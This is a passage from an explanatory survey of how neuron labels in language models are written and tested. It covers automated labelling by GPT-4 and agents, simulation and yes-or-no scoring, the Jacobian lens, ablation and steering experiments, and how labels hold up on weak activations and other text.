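Bills and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's labels tended to be too broad. They wrote a set of "neuron puzzles", made-up neurons whose correct labels are known, which make this error easy to see. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* reports GPT-4's answers to several of them. One puzzle neuron responds only to years that are historically inaccurate. With OpenAI's original prompt, GPT-4 described it as responding to "numerical representations of specific years in historical events". Another responds to the idea of stopping something, but only when the text negates it. GPT-4 labelled it as responding to verbs about stopping.

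Both answers name the topic but omit the condition. The people-counting neuron has the same structure, a common kind of token plus a condition on the context, so a labeller that makes this mistake would call it a neuron for numbers. Some neurons of this kind may already have labels like "numerical values" in public collections. The unscored descriptions of neuron 679 in GPT-2 small mention number words and quantities, and they would look much the same whether or not the neuron responded specifically to counts of people.

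Three of four revised prompts produced labels that correctly identified the inaccurate years. The fourth produced "numbers related to historic dates". A bad label may therefore result from the prompt, so it is weak evidence that a neuron has no simple description.

Labelling methods can also be tested on units whose correct descriptions are already known, which is a firmer test than relying on a simulator's predictions. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called SASC, which summarises the short phrases that a unit responds to most, then scores the summary by generating new text from it. The score is how much more strongly the unit responds to this text than to unrelated text, in standard deviations. On artificial units with known descriptions, SASC recovered 88% of the descriptions, and about 67% when the researchers added noise or restricted the phrases it could use. These figures probably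 overstate how well SASC works, because the phrases came from the same dataset as the descriptions and so were likely to include good examples of each concept.

### Twenty-five guesses at a time

In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research lab, labelled all 458,752 neurons in a much newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They labelled each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, for a total of 917,504 labels. They kept the overall loop from 2023 but changed nearly every part of it.

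The labelling model now read normal passages instead of a column of tokens and numbers. It read 10 to 20 passages at a time, with marks around the tokens where the neuron fired strongly. It wrote 25 candidate labels from varying selections of passages, and a simulator scored each on 25 held-out passages, 20 with very strong firings and five chosen at random. The highest-scoring candidate became the label.

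Making more guesses was the most effective change. One neuron in the last layer fired in a notice to shareholders, a bug report, a Russian message about datasets and an Italian one about black holes. Five of the guesses for it were:

| Candidate label, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
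| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| Stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

Those passages share a spelling, so a person skimming them for a shared subject would probably have given up. The benefit of extra guesses shrinks quickly, however. Choi and colleagues got better results by training the labelling model, GPT-4o-mini, on the winning labels for 2,000 neurons. After that, 50 guesses did as well as 150 had before.

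GPT-4 would have been far too slow and expensive as a simulator for this many candidate labels, so Choi and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to predict activations instead, using labels and passages paired with the true activations. Writing the labels cost about $15,950 and scoring them about $5,170, or 4.6 cents per neuron. The project's best human labeller took 3.6 minutes per label, and at that speed would have needed over 27,000 hours to label just the positive or just the negative activations of every neuron.

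The human labeller, one of the paper's authors, wrote labels for 100 random neurons and could see the simulator's score and try again. On new passages, the machine's labels scored 0.61 on average and the human's 0.55, and the machine's scored higher for 75 of the neurons. The comparison isn't quite even, since the human tried about three labels per neuron and the machine 25. The simulator had also learned from machine-written labels, so it may have given high scores to wording that means little to a person. A larger Llama model without this training still scored the machine's labels higher, but both averages were lower, at 0.38 for the machine and 0.34 for the human.

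The same labels score 0.61 or 0.38 depending on the simulator. The difference between either score and the 0.151 from 2023 doesn't measure progress in labelling, because the simulator, the labelled model and the test passages also changed. Comparisons within one set-up are safer. In Llama, average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose, so the lowest average was among the layers where one would look for concept neurons. In layers 14 to 18, the scores formed two clusters, one of neurons with good labels and one of neurons with poor labels.

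Generating more candidate labels doesn't help if the scoring fails to penalise labels that are too broad. Suppose a neuron responds only to counts of soldiers, and one of its 25 candidate labels is "counts of people". At the made-up but plausible rate used earlier, 1,500 counts of people per million tokens, five random passages of 65 tokens contain an average of about half a count in total. The test therefore usually includes no counts of other people, such as nurses or jurors, that would show the label is too broad, and the broad label can score as well as the right one. When Choi and colleagues used the labels, they found "bible" neurons firing on text that had nothing to do with the Bible, and concluded that they needed a score based on precision.

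### Yes-or-no tests

Many recent papers skip the token-by-token predictions and have a judge model predict only whether the neuron fires somewhere in a passage. In a typical version, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to describe a neuron from the contexts where it fires most strongly. GPT-4o-mini then uses the description to sort 20 new examples into the ten that make the neuron fire and the ten that don't. The active examples are drawn at random, with stronger firings more likely to be chosen.

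The paper's sparse model, which lets only the most active units through, had an average score of 0.866 over 100 neurons. This was 43% better than an ordinary model with the same prediction error, which puts the ordinary model at about 0.61. Because guessing gets 0.5, the 43% figure understates the difference. The ordinary model's labels were barely useful, while the sparse model's took the judge almost three-quarters of the way from guessing to a perfect score. As with SoLU in 2022, limiting how many neurons fire seems to make them easier to label. The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a recognisable concept in every one, including loud noises and the moral at the end of a story.

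Descriptions of units can fail when they are tested on new cases. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) looked for rules describing which tokens make the units of a sparse autoencoder fire. It found a rule for 79% of randomly chosen units, but only 26% passed a held-out test. The rules usually described only the core of what a unit responded to. The paper also looked at the tokens on which two units fire together. For some pairs, a language model found nothing in common between the units, but the shared tokens formed a clear concept. A collection that labels each unit separately would have no entry for such a concept. "Counts of people" could be an example, if it exists only where a number neuron and a people neuron overlap.

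Machine labels are now fairly cheap. EleutherAI, an open research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million learned features of GPT-2 with an open model would cost about $1,300, less than a tenth of a cent each, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. Human judgment is still expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a computer-vision paper, budgets about $2.20 to have three people rate 180 inputs for one neuron and one label, and even then expects an error of 20 to 25% in the estimated correlation. At that rate, evaluating one label for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would cost about a million dollars. Evaluating a few hundred neurons would be affordable and would at least show how far the machine's scores can be trusted.

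### Labels from agents that run experiments

Nanda advises newcomers to change the text and see what happens. A model that only reads a fixed set of passages can't do this, but an agent can. MAIA, an early agent, worked on image models. Atkinson and Feucht describe how it looked up the images that activated a unit most strongly, generated new ones, edited them, and used the results to choose its next experiment. On artificial units with known answers, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels to those of an earlier one-step method, and slightly preferred them to labels written by people with the same tools.

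Tigges and colleagues applied this approach to neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in November 2026. Their agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a description of it, and other models then worked only from that description. The main results came from three tests.

In the first test, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. This is a strong result compared with the labels of 2023, and it rules out descriptions that are simply wrong. It is much less informative about descriptions that are slightly wrong, because random text rarely comes close to a neuron's trigger. For example, suppose the soldier neuron were labeled "counts of people", which wrongly includes nurses, jurors, passengers and everyone else who isn't a soldier. At 1,500 counts of people per million tokens, about 9% of random 65-token passages contain one. A judge using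 this label would be right about every passage that fired the neuron and about 91% of the random ones. If the test used equal numbers of each, the judge's accuracy would be roughly 95%.

The same judge scores only 50% when passages that count nurses and jurors replace the random ones. The 95% would therefore look the same if many of the Goodfire labels were too broad, though none of this shows that they are.

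The simulation test is closer to ablation scoring, which took too much compute for OpenAI to use in most cases. The test removes a neuron, which makes the model's predictions worse, then puts back activations predicted from the neuron's description and measures how much of the damage they repair. For strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence, the predicted activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. With invented numbers, if removing a neuron raised the prediction error by 0.010 and a replacement could undo at most 0.008 of that, the predicted activations would undo about 0.006.

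This is probably the most informative of the three figures. The judge has to get the right tokens and roughly the right strengths, and the score weights each mistake by the harm it does. An error on a token where the neuron hardly matters barely lowers the score, which seems fair if the aim is to understand the model. But the 73% is a share of a ceiling, not of all the damage, and the figure leaves out the weaker activations. Like the other scores, it can also miss false predictions if near misses are rare in the test text. For example, a label that wrongly predicts activation on a count of nurses loses no points on a passage that doesn't mention nurses.

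In the last test, a model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is the closest equivalent in language to the first line of evidence for the curve detectors, where adjusting an image to excite the neuron produced curves. A description that leads to such strong activations must include something the neuron responds to, and the model can't have copied the text from the corpus, since nothing there made the neuron fire as strongly.

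Text written to match a label can contain other things too. Someone writing from the label "counts of people" would eventually write a paragraph full of soldiers, and a neuron that responds to soldiers would fire strongly. The text may also be unlike anything people write, with the trigger in every clause, and a neuron may respond to it differently than to a single "forty" in a news report.

An agent that can write text to excite a neuron can also test the neuron's label by writing text that fits the label and checking whether the neuron responds. Ma and colleagues searched for counterexamples to "reasoning" labels in roughly this way. To pass this test, a label for the soldier neuron would have to mention soldiers.

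## How to check what a neuron adds to the model's output

Most tests of a label compare it with the neuron's firings. Ablation scoring also uses the output, but only to decide how much each wrong prediction matters, so it doesn't show what the neuron contributes. Neurons that fire on the same thing can affect the output in different ways. For example, a neuron that fires on counts of people could make "who" more likely as the next word, make "percent" less likely, or keep the number available for a later question like "How many were there?"

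What a neuron detects does not always indicate what it adds to the model's output, as the OPT neuron for "weather" and the Llama neuron for "John" show. A researcher can check what a neuron adds by reading its output vector, switching it off, or raising and lowering its activation.

### Reading the output vector directly

A model turns the last version of the residual stream into next-token scores by multiplying it by a matrix, usually written W_U, that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the same matrix shows how the neuron changes every token's score:

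```
change in scores = activation × (W_U · w_out)
```

Suppose W_U · w_out is 0.4 for "who" and −0.1 for "which", and the neuron's activation is 3. The neuron then adds 1.2 to the score for "who" and subtracts 0.3 from the score for "which". This raises the score for "who" relative to "which" by 1.5, which multiplies the odds of "who" over "which" by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

The calculation leaves out the last normalisation step, which divides the whole stream by a measure of its size before the model applies W_U. If the divisor is 2, the gap grows by only 0.75 and the odds roughly double. This step divides every token's score by the same number, so the order of the tokens in the neuron's list stays the same.

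Anthropic's researchers could check their base64 neuron this way because their model had only one layer, so nothing else came between the neuron and the scores. The result was useful evidence because it came from the weights, not from the passages that had suggested the label.

A neuron in layer 12 of a 32-layer model has 19 more blocks after it. Its output still reaches the end of the residual stream, so the calculation gives its direct effect correctly. But later attention and MLP layers also take that output as input, and the neuron's direct effect may be smaller than its effect through those layers. For example, a neuron might add a vector that represents "Texas", which later neurons use to produce "Austin". Multiplying the neuron's output vector by W_U could show "Texas", or nothing readable, and would miss "Austin".

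### The Jacobian lens

A lens is a tool that translates a model's internal vectors into words. The oldest one discussed here, the logit lens, applies W_U to the residual stream at a middle layer as if it were the last layer. This assumes that a direction in the stream means the same thing at every layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for what the later layers do.

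A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, it records how much each number in the final stream would change if each number in the middle-layer stream rose slightly. For a model whose stream has 4,096 numbers, the table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Building and using the lens takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt, choose a layer and a token position, and calculate the slopes from the stream there to the final stream at the same position and every later one.
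2. Repeat this for other positions and for 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text, and average all the tables. This gives one matrix, J, for the layer.
3. Multiply the vector of interest by J. The result estimates what the vector will have become by the end of the model.
4. Normalise the result, multiply it by W_U and read off the tokens with the highest scores.

For a stream vector h at layer ℓ, the formulas are:

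```
J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t   (over prompts, t, and t′ ≥ t)

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))
```

To check what a neuron adds to the model's output, the researcher replaces h with the neuron's output vector. For a gated neuron, reading the same vector with its sign reversed is also useful, and the reversed vector is the relevant one for the "John" neuron.

The average separates what a vector generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses it in one prompt. The figures below are invented, and show how much one unit of a neuron's output might raise two scores:

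| Prompt | "Texas" | "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| A question about state capitals | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A chilli recipe | 0.5 | 0 |
| A list of cattle ranches | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Judged on the first prompt alone, this would look like an Austin neuron. The average puts "Texas" first.

Averaging can make the lens less accurate for neurons that act only in particular places. The lens estimates a vector's average effect across all positions in ordinary text, but a people-counting neuron adds its vector only at numbers. If the vector makes "who" much more likely after a number but has little effect elsewhere, the average will mostly reflect the other positions and understate what the neuron does. A researcher could avoid this by averaging only over positions where the current token is a number.

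The lens also works only with single tokens, apart from some extensions the paper describes. "People" and "who" are single tokens in most models, but no token means "a count of people", so the lens could at best give a list of related words for that concept.

The lens's best-known weakness is that its readings are noisy and mostly make no sense in roughly the first third of a model. In a 32-layer model, that is up to about layer 10, so a search for concept neurons in layers 5 to 22 would begin where the lens is least reliable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace part of the noise to certain token positions whose slopes are so erratic that they spoil the average. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly serve to discard the bad clusters.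 It also calculates the slopes with a more stable method from another variant, the R-lens, and filters out tokens that appear in readings for no good reason. In their tests, it brought up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

*The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), a guide to these variants, loosely defines a lens as something whose output is human-interpretable and "maybe causally relevant". The "maybe" is warranted because the slopes behind the lens, though a kind of causal estimate, hold only for small changes and describe an average prompt. Finding out whether a neuron affects the model's output on a particular sentence requires an experiment on that sentence.

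### Switching a neuron off

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a fixed value and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The value can be zero or the neuron's average activation over some body of text.

For a neuron that is almost always inactive, setting the activation to zero has nearly the same effect as setting it to its average. If its activation is 4 at "twelve" and its average is 0.05, zeroing it removes 4 times its output vector and using the average removes 3.95 times. But suppose another neuron's activation is near 3 on most text and rises to 4 on counts of people. Zeroing that neuron also removes the usual 3, which the later layers received throughout training. The model may then make mistakes because those layers receive input unlike their training input, and the researcher may wrongly attribute the mistakes to the loss of information about people. Using the average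 removes only the increase of about 1.

Arora and colleagues used averages rather than zeros in their main tests because zeroing, though simpler, can push activations outside their normal range. Tigges and colleagues and inneratom-ai used zeroing when they measured how many neurons a model needs at each token.

The text used for the average matters too. If a researcher averages a people-counting neuron's activation only over counts of people, the average will be about 4, and the ablation will have almost no effect. Averaging over ordinary text, or over equal numbers of people and parcels, avoids this problem.

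For a group of neurons, there are two experiments to run: fix everything outside the group, or fix the group itself. Arora and colleagues turn these into two scores, which they call faithfulness and completeness:

```
faithfulness = (m with only the group working − m with nothing working)
               / (m of the full model − m with nothing working)

completeness = (m with everything but the group working − m with nothing working)
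               / (m of the full model − m with nothing working)
```

Here m measures the behaviour, such as the score for "are" minus the score for "is", and "nothing working" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. If m is 4 in the full model and 0.5 with nothing working, a group that gives 3.8 alone has a faithfulness of 3.3/3.5, or 0.94. If the model without the group gives 0.6, completeness is 0.1/3.5, or 0.03. Despite the name, a low completeness score is good, because little of the behaviour remains without the group.

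A single neuron will nearly always score badly on both measures, because keeping only one neuron out of 459,000 preserves almost none of the behaviour, and removing one usually changes almost nothing. The more useful figure is the share of the behaviour that disappears without the neuron, which is 1 minus the completeness score. Even 5% would be remarkable for one neuron in a large model, if the result also held for new sentences.

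### Turning a neuron up or down

Steering multiplies the neuron's activation by a factor α:

```
steered activation   = α × original activation
change to the stream = (α − 1) × original activation × w_out
```

Suppose we multiply the neuron's activation by a factor α. Setting α = 1 changes nothing, and α = 0 ablates the neuron to zero. At α = 2 the neuron adds twice its usual amount, and at α = −1 it adds the usual amount with the opposite sign. Testing several values shows whether the effect grows smoothly with the activation, and smooth growth is more convincing than one striking result at an extreme value.

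Multiplying a neuron's activation has no effect when the activation is zero. To test whether a people-counting neuron can make a model treat parcels as people, a researcher therefore has to set its activation to the value it normally has after "nurses", or add its output vector directly to the residual stream. The search that made Qwen3-8B describe itself as a smallpox virus used the second method. Under the strong interventions in the *Neuron Persona Library*, about a third of replies changed when only the batching of the prompts changed. Interventions closer to the neuron's normal range have smaller effects but are better evidence of what the neuron does in practice.

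Researchers can also swap one concept for another. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the Jacobian lens paper for general readers, gives several examples with lens directions, which are not neurons but raise the same issues. In one, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before Claude answered "soccer". This was only a correlation, because the lens might have picked up a record of a decision the model had made elsewhere. When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" direction with an equally strong "Rugby" one, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby.

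In another test, Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" partway through the computation changed the answer from 8 to 6. This is better evidence than an ablation that only makes the answer wrong, because almost any serious damage can stop a model from outputting 8, but very few kinds would make it output 6.

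The swaps also show that testing on one task isn't enough. When Claude read a Spanish passage, changing "Spanish" to "French" made it say that the language was French and name Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish. If the researchers had tried only the last task, they might have concluded that the direction had nothing to do with language. A neuron for counts of people could likewise affect answers to questions about the text without affecting its grammar, or the other way round.

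### The Texas circuit

Arora and colleagues used steering to test whether groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct do what their labels suggest. Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. An earlier study had found learned features for these steps in a different model. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions of this type and looked for the same two kinds of step in neurons.

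RelP, their attribution method, had narrowed the Dallas question to 257 neurons, each with at least 0.5% of the total score of the five likeliest next tokens. They had sorted 23 of these into six groups by label, and they steered each group with a single value of α between −4 and 4:

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 | Yes |
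| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 | No |
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23, 23 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31, 31 | Yes |

The changes matched the labels. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model still answered with a state capital, but for a different state. So it could still do the second step, finding a capital, but no longer had the information about which state to use. General damage to the model would be unlikely to have such a specific effect.

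The failure of the state group is harder to interpret. The top answer can stay the same even if its probability falls from 90% to 50%, and other neurons may supply the same information. Or the six neurons may respond to the word "state" in the question without doing much to answer it. Their labels look as good as the other neurons' labels, so a good label and a share of the credit didn't guarantee a visible effect.

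The other groups give somewhat weaker evidence than the table suggests. The researchers chose the 23 neurons for their readable labels, so it is less surprising that they fit categories already known from the earlier study. One of the two Dallas neurons has a label that is mainly about Houston. Choosing α from a wide range also gives each group several chances to change the answer. If a random group had a 5% chance of changing it at any one setting, it would have a 40% chance over ten independent settings. The true figure would be lower because nearby settings aren't independent. Steering random groups of the same size, with the same freedom to choose α, would show how often the answer changes by chance.

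Testing a single neuron avoids some of these problems. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the most credit in the "say a capital" group, and the label for its negative activations is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues steered it on all 50 questions at nine values of α, from 0 to 2, and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. In most cases, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

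The question doesn't mention Texas, so the model had worked out the state and needed the neuron mainly to get from the state to its capital. The "is" in the label describes where the neuron acts, and "say a capital" describes what it does. Someone who read only the label might have taken it for a neuron for a common verb.

This is among the best causal evidence that a single neuron in a current language model has an identifiable function, but it comes from only one style of question. A prompt such as "The largest city in Texas is" would show whether the neuron pushes the model towards capitals even when the right answer is not a capital. A question about France would show whether its function extends beyond the American states.

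### Different triggers, one output

The "John" neuron adds the same thing to the model's output each time it fires, though it looks polysemantic if you read only the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that many neurons are easier to understand by what they add to the output than by what activates them. They interpreted neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens, then tested those interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

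In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is strong evidence against the view that neurons are hopeless mixtures of concepts, but it concerns only their outputs and doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one trigger. A neuron that adds "people" might fire on crews, juries, pronouns and the names of football clubs. It would still count as adding one concept, but it wouldn't fit the label "fires on numbers when they count people". The number of neurons with one nameable job therefore depends partly on whether "job" means what triggers the neuron or what it adds to the output.

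Their finding that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers could hold even though the stream's coordinates change with depth, which is why a Jacobian lens is needed. Most layers may share a set of coordinates that differs from those of the last few, where the model prepares its next token. If so, an early neuron's output vector could be read with the lens for a middle layer, where readings are clearer. Nobody appears to have tested whether this works well enough to avoid the noise in the first third of the model.

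Shone and Dunlap also looked at how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, which agrees with earlier evidence that facts aren't stored in single neurons. But the neurons involved mostly represented recognizable concepts related to the fact. If the model were asked who wrote the fourth Gospel, for example, some neurons might add "John", others "apostle" and others "Bible". When several neurons each carry part of an answer, ablating one may change nothing even if all of their labels are right.

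In a companion piece, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, which depends on when a neuron fires, and to steer models, which depends on what a neuron adds to the output. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but their output vectors steered about as well as vectors that researchers had trained. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

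The gap between the two results is consistent with the idea that outputs are cleaner than triggers, but there is a simpler explanation. A classifier trained on examples of harmful text learns what its makers count as harmful, and a neuron in the model may not separate harmful from harmless text in the same way. Steering only requires the neuron to push the output in roughly the right direction. It also bypasses the conditions under which the neuron would normally fire, so successful steering doesn't show whether the neuron's trigger is labeled correctly.

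### What would show that a neuron uses counts of people

For the people-counting neuron, a researcher could start by ranking words by how much the neuron's output vector raises or lowers their scores. If words like "who", "people" and "them" came near the top and "which" or "items" near the bottom, the neuron might help the model choose words that refer to people. It would also make sense if the neuron lowered the scores of "percent", "dollars" and "miles", which are common after numbers but wrong after a count of people.

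The reading should then lead to a prediction that can fail. Suppose it suggests that the neuron raises "who". The researcher can measure the score for "who" minus the score for "that" after the last word of each text, and change the neuron's activation at that word only. For a neuron with the published label, the results might look like this:

| Text | Neuron's activation | Preference for "who", before | After |
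|---|---|---|---|
| The nurses came in. I counted twelve | Fixed at its average | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| The nurses came in. I saw some | Fixed at its average | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| The parcels came in. I counted twelve | Fixed at its average | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| The parcels came in. I counted twelve | Raised to its value after "nurses" | −1.5 | −0.9 |

The figures are invented to illustrate the pattern. A neuron for people in general would probably change the result in the second row, and a neuron for all numbers would probably change it in the third. The last row is equivalent to swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby". It tests whether the neuron can move the model towards people when the text is about something else.

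The effect may also appear later than the next token, so measuring only that token could miss it. In "I counted twelve, all of whom", the word "whom" depends on the twelve being people, but it comes a few tokens after the number, and attention would have to carry the neuron's contribution there. A question at the end, such as "How many people were there?", would test whether the model uses the neuron to remember the count.

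These results would need a baseline for comparison. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for them. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives.

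A researcher could repeat the experiment on 200 other neurons from the same layer that fire about as strongly on the same numbers. If fixing each neuron separately at its average lowers the preference for "who" by 0.6 or more in 40 cases, the candidate's drop of 0.6 is not unusual. If this happens in none of them, the result would be hard to attribute to chance. The comparison should include a few neurons known to respond to people or to numbers, since those are the most likely ways for the label to be wrong.

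Finding no effect wouldn't rule out a contribution from the candidate neuron, because other neurons might have the same effect. The researcher could then hold its activation fixed, along with those of neurons that have similar output vectors, and see whether the preference for "who" falls. Finding an effect wouldn't establish what activates the neuron. A neuron that responds to hospital vocabulary could increase the preference for "who" after "nurses" and pass every test in the table until someone tried "jury" or "choir".

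The 2022 report on the people-counting neuron includes no reading of its output vector, no ablation and no steering. Llama's neuron 3064 in layer 26, whose label mentions counts of "sisters", would be easier to check. Its weights are public, and it is late enough in the model for the Jacobian lens to work on it.

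## Whether a label holds for weak activations, other text and other models

A test of a label covers only certain activation levels, certain kinds of text and one trained model. The evidence for the people-counting label is narrow in all three respects. It consists of strong activations, on text that Anthropic chose, from one family of models. Before using such a label elsewhere, a researcher has to find out how much of it still applies.

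### Weaker firings

SoLU shrinks any signal that a layer spreads over several neurons, but the extra LayerNorm step after it can undo this. LayerNorm subtracts the layer's average activation at a token and divides by the standard deviation, so a layer full of small activations comes out about as large as any other. In this four-neuron example, one feature has the first neuron to itself and another is spread over the last two:

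| Features present | Inputs | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| The spread one | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0.37, 0.37 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| Both | 4, 0, 1, 1 | 3.6, 0, 0.04, 0.04 | 1.73, −0.60, −0.57, −0.57 |

After SoLU, the spread feature is a tenth as strong as the first feature, so anyone looking only at strong activations would miss it. After LayerNorm, it is more than half as strong as the first. When both features are present, the spread feature almost vanishes, because the last two neurons are only 0.03 above the second. A spread feature can therefore reach later layers, but mainly at tokens where no feature with its own neuron is active.

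Elhage and colleagues added LayerNorm to their SoLU models because, without it, the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. They later suspected that hidden features of this kind explained part of the improvement from adding it. To check, they collected texts at many levels of activation, before and after the LayerNorm. One of them studied a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially when the words described body parts, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit that pattern. Among the weak activations, unrelated text was far more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and unblinded, but the team thought the effect was too striking to be an artefact.

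The paper's displays show activations from before the LayerNorm, but later layers receive the activations from after it. So even a perfect display for the people-counting neuron would not show what else the neuron passes on to them.

The team later added a caveat to the paper that reading the texts that activate a neuron most strongly shows only whether it has one meaning when it fires strongly. They had hoped that such neurons would usually have one meaning at every level of activation, but further experiments made them less optimistic, at least for models designed to have clean strong activations, which arguably include SoLU models.

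The 2022 ratings contained a hint of this. One of the three raters was less willing to ignore small activations and accepted about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two accepted about 40%. All three accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons.

Weak firings can be just as misleading in ordinary models, even though these have no LayerNorm inside the MLP layer. If a concept's direction is slightly off a neuron's axis, other concepts can have a small component along that axis and make the neuron fire weakly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) suggest a similar reason for the odd weak firings of their learned features in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

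They also changed how they sampled texts, dividing the range from zero to a unit's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and drawing texts from each. A blinded annotator then scored every interval against one overall label. This gives each level of activation the same attention, whereas a random sample of firings would be nearly all weak and a list of top texts is all strong. The median neuron in their model scored zero, which meant the annotator couldn't form a guess. That model had only one layer and 512 neurons, though, so the score is weak evidence about neurons in large models.

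Sampling at every level raises the question of how much a weak firing should count. One of the learned features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Among its weakest activations the share is only 25%, and above an activation of 5 it is 98%. Counting firings, weighting them by strength and looking only at the strongest can give three very different pictures of the same unit. Here are invented figures for a people-counting neuron:

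| Activation | Firings | Average activation | Share that fit the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 700 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 to 3 | 200 | 2 | 70% |
| Above 3 | 100 | 5 | 98% |

Judging from a list of top texts, the label would appear to be 98% right. It is right for 413 of 1,000 firings, or 41%, when every firing counts equally. When each firing is weighted by its activation, the label scores 857.5 out of 1,250, or 69%.

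If stronger activations affect the output more, as the curve-detector study assumed, the weighted figure is usually the most useful of the three. Bricken and colleagues can defend this assumption for their own model because it has only one layer, but they concede that they have only heuristic arguments for deeper models.

It is better to measure a firing's effect than to judge it by the size of the activation. The attribution scores that Arora and colleagues use multiply the activation by a slope that differs from one sentence to the next. An activation of 4 with a slope of 0.05 scores 0.2, while an activation of 1 with a slope of 0.5 scores 0.5. So a weak firing can matter more than a strong one in a particular sentence, even though Tigges and colleagues found that one large model predicts text nearly as well without most of its weak activations. For a single neuron, a researcher can also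 measure the effect directly instead of estimating it, by ablating the neuron at a few hundred sampled firings, one at a time. This takes only a few hundred runs.

Weak activations that don't fit the label aren't always errors. Bricken and colleagues compared a feature for DNA sequences with a simple program that recognised strings of the letters A, T, C and G. In nearly all the sampled cases where the two disagreed, the text was DNA and the program was too strict. In one case the feature fired on the characters that conventionally come just before a sequence, and switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed.

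A people-counting neuron might similarly fire weakly on "of" in "a crew of", because a count of people is about to follow. Under the 2022 caption this is a false alarm, but it would be evidence for a better label, such as "a count of people is here or about to come". To extend the caption to weak firings, a researcher would need to sample firings from each activation interval, have somebody who can't see the activations sort them, and report the share that fit the label in each interval. In a SoLU model, the researcher would have to repeat this with the activations after the LayerNorm.

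### Other text

The best-known warning that a label may not hold on other text comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). BERT is an older Google model that reads a whole sentence at once and turns it into vectors. The researchers gave it 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the final vector of 768 numbers at a marker that BERT places at the start. They treated each number as a neuron and read the ten sentences from each source that gave it the highest values.

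Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning every time, but a different one for each source:

| Source | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They describe historical events and begin with a date |
| Online novels | A character takes an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat |

Other neurons behaved the same way, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four sources. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top-ten list or a random selection. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons and 14% of the random selections. Both also saw one in 82% of the top-ten lists for random directions, which combine all 768 numbers with arbitrary weights. A convincing pattern was therefore not evidence that a neuron was special.

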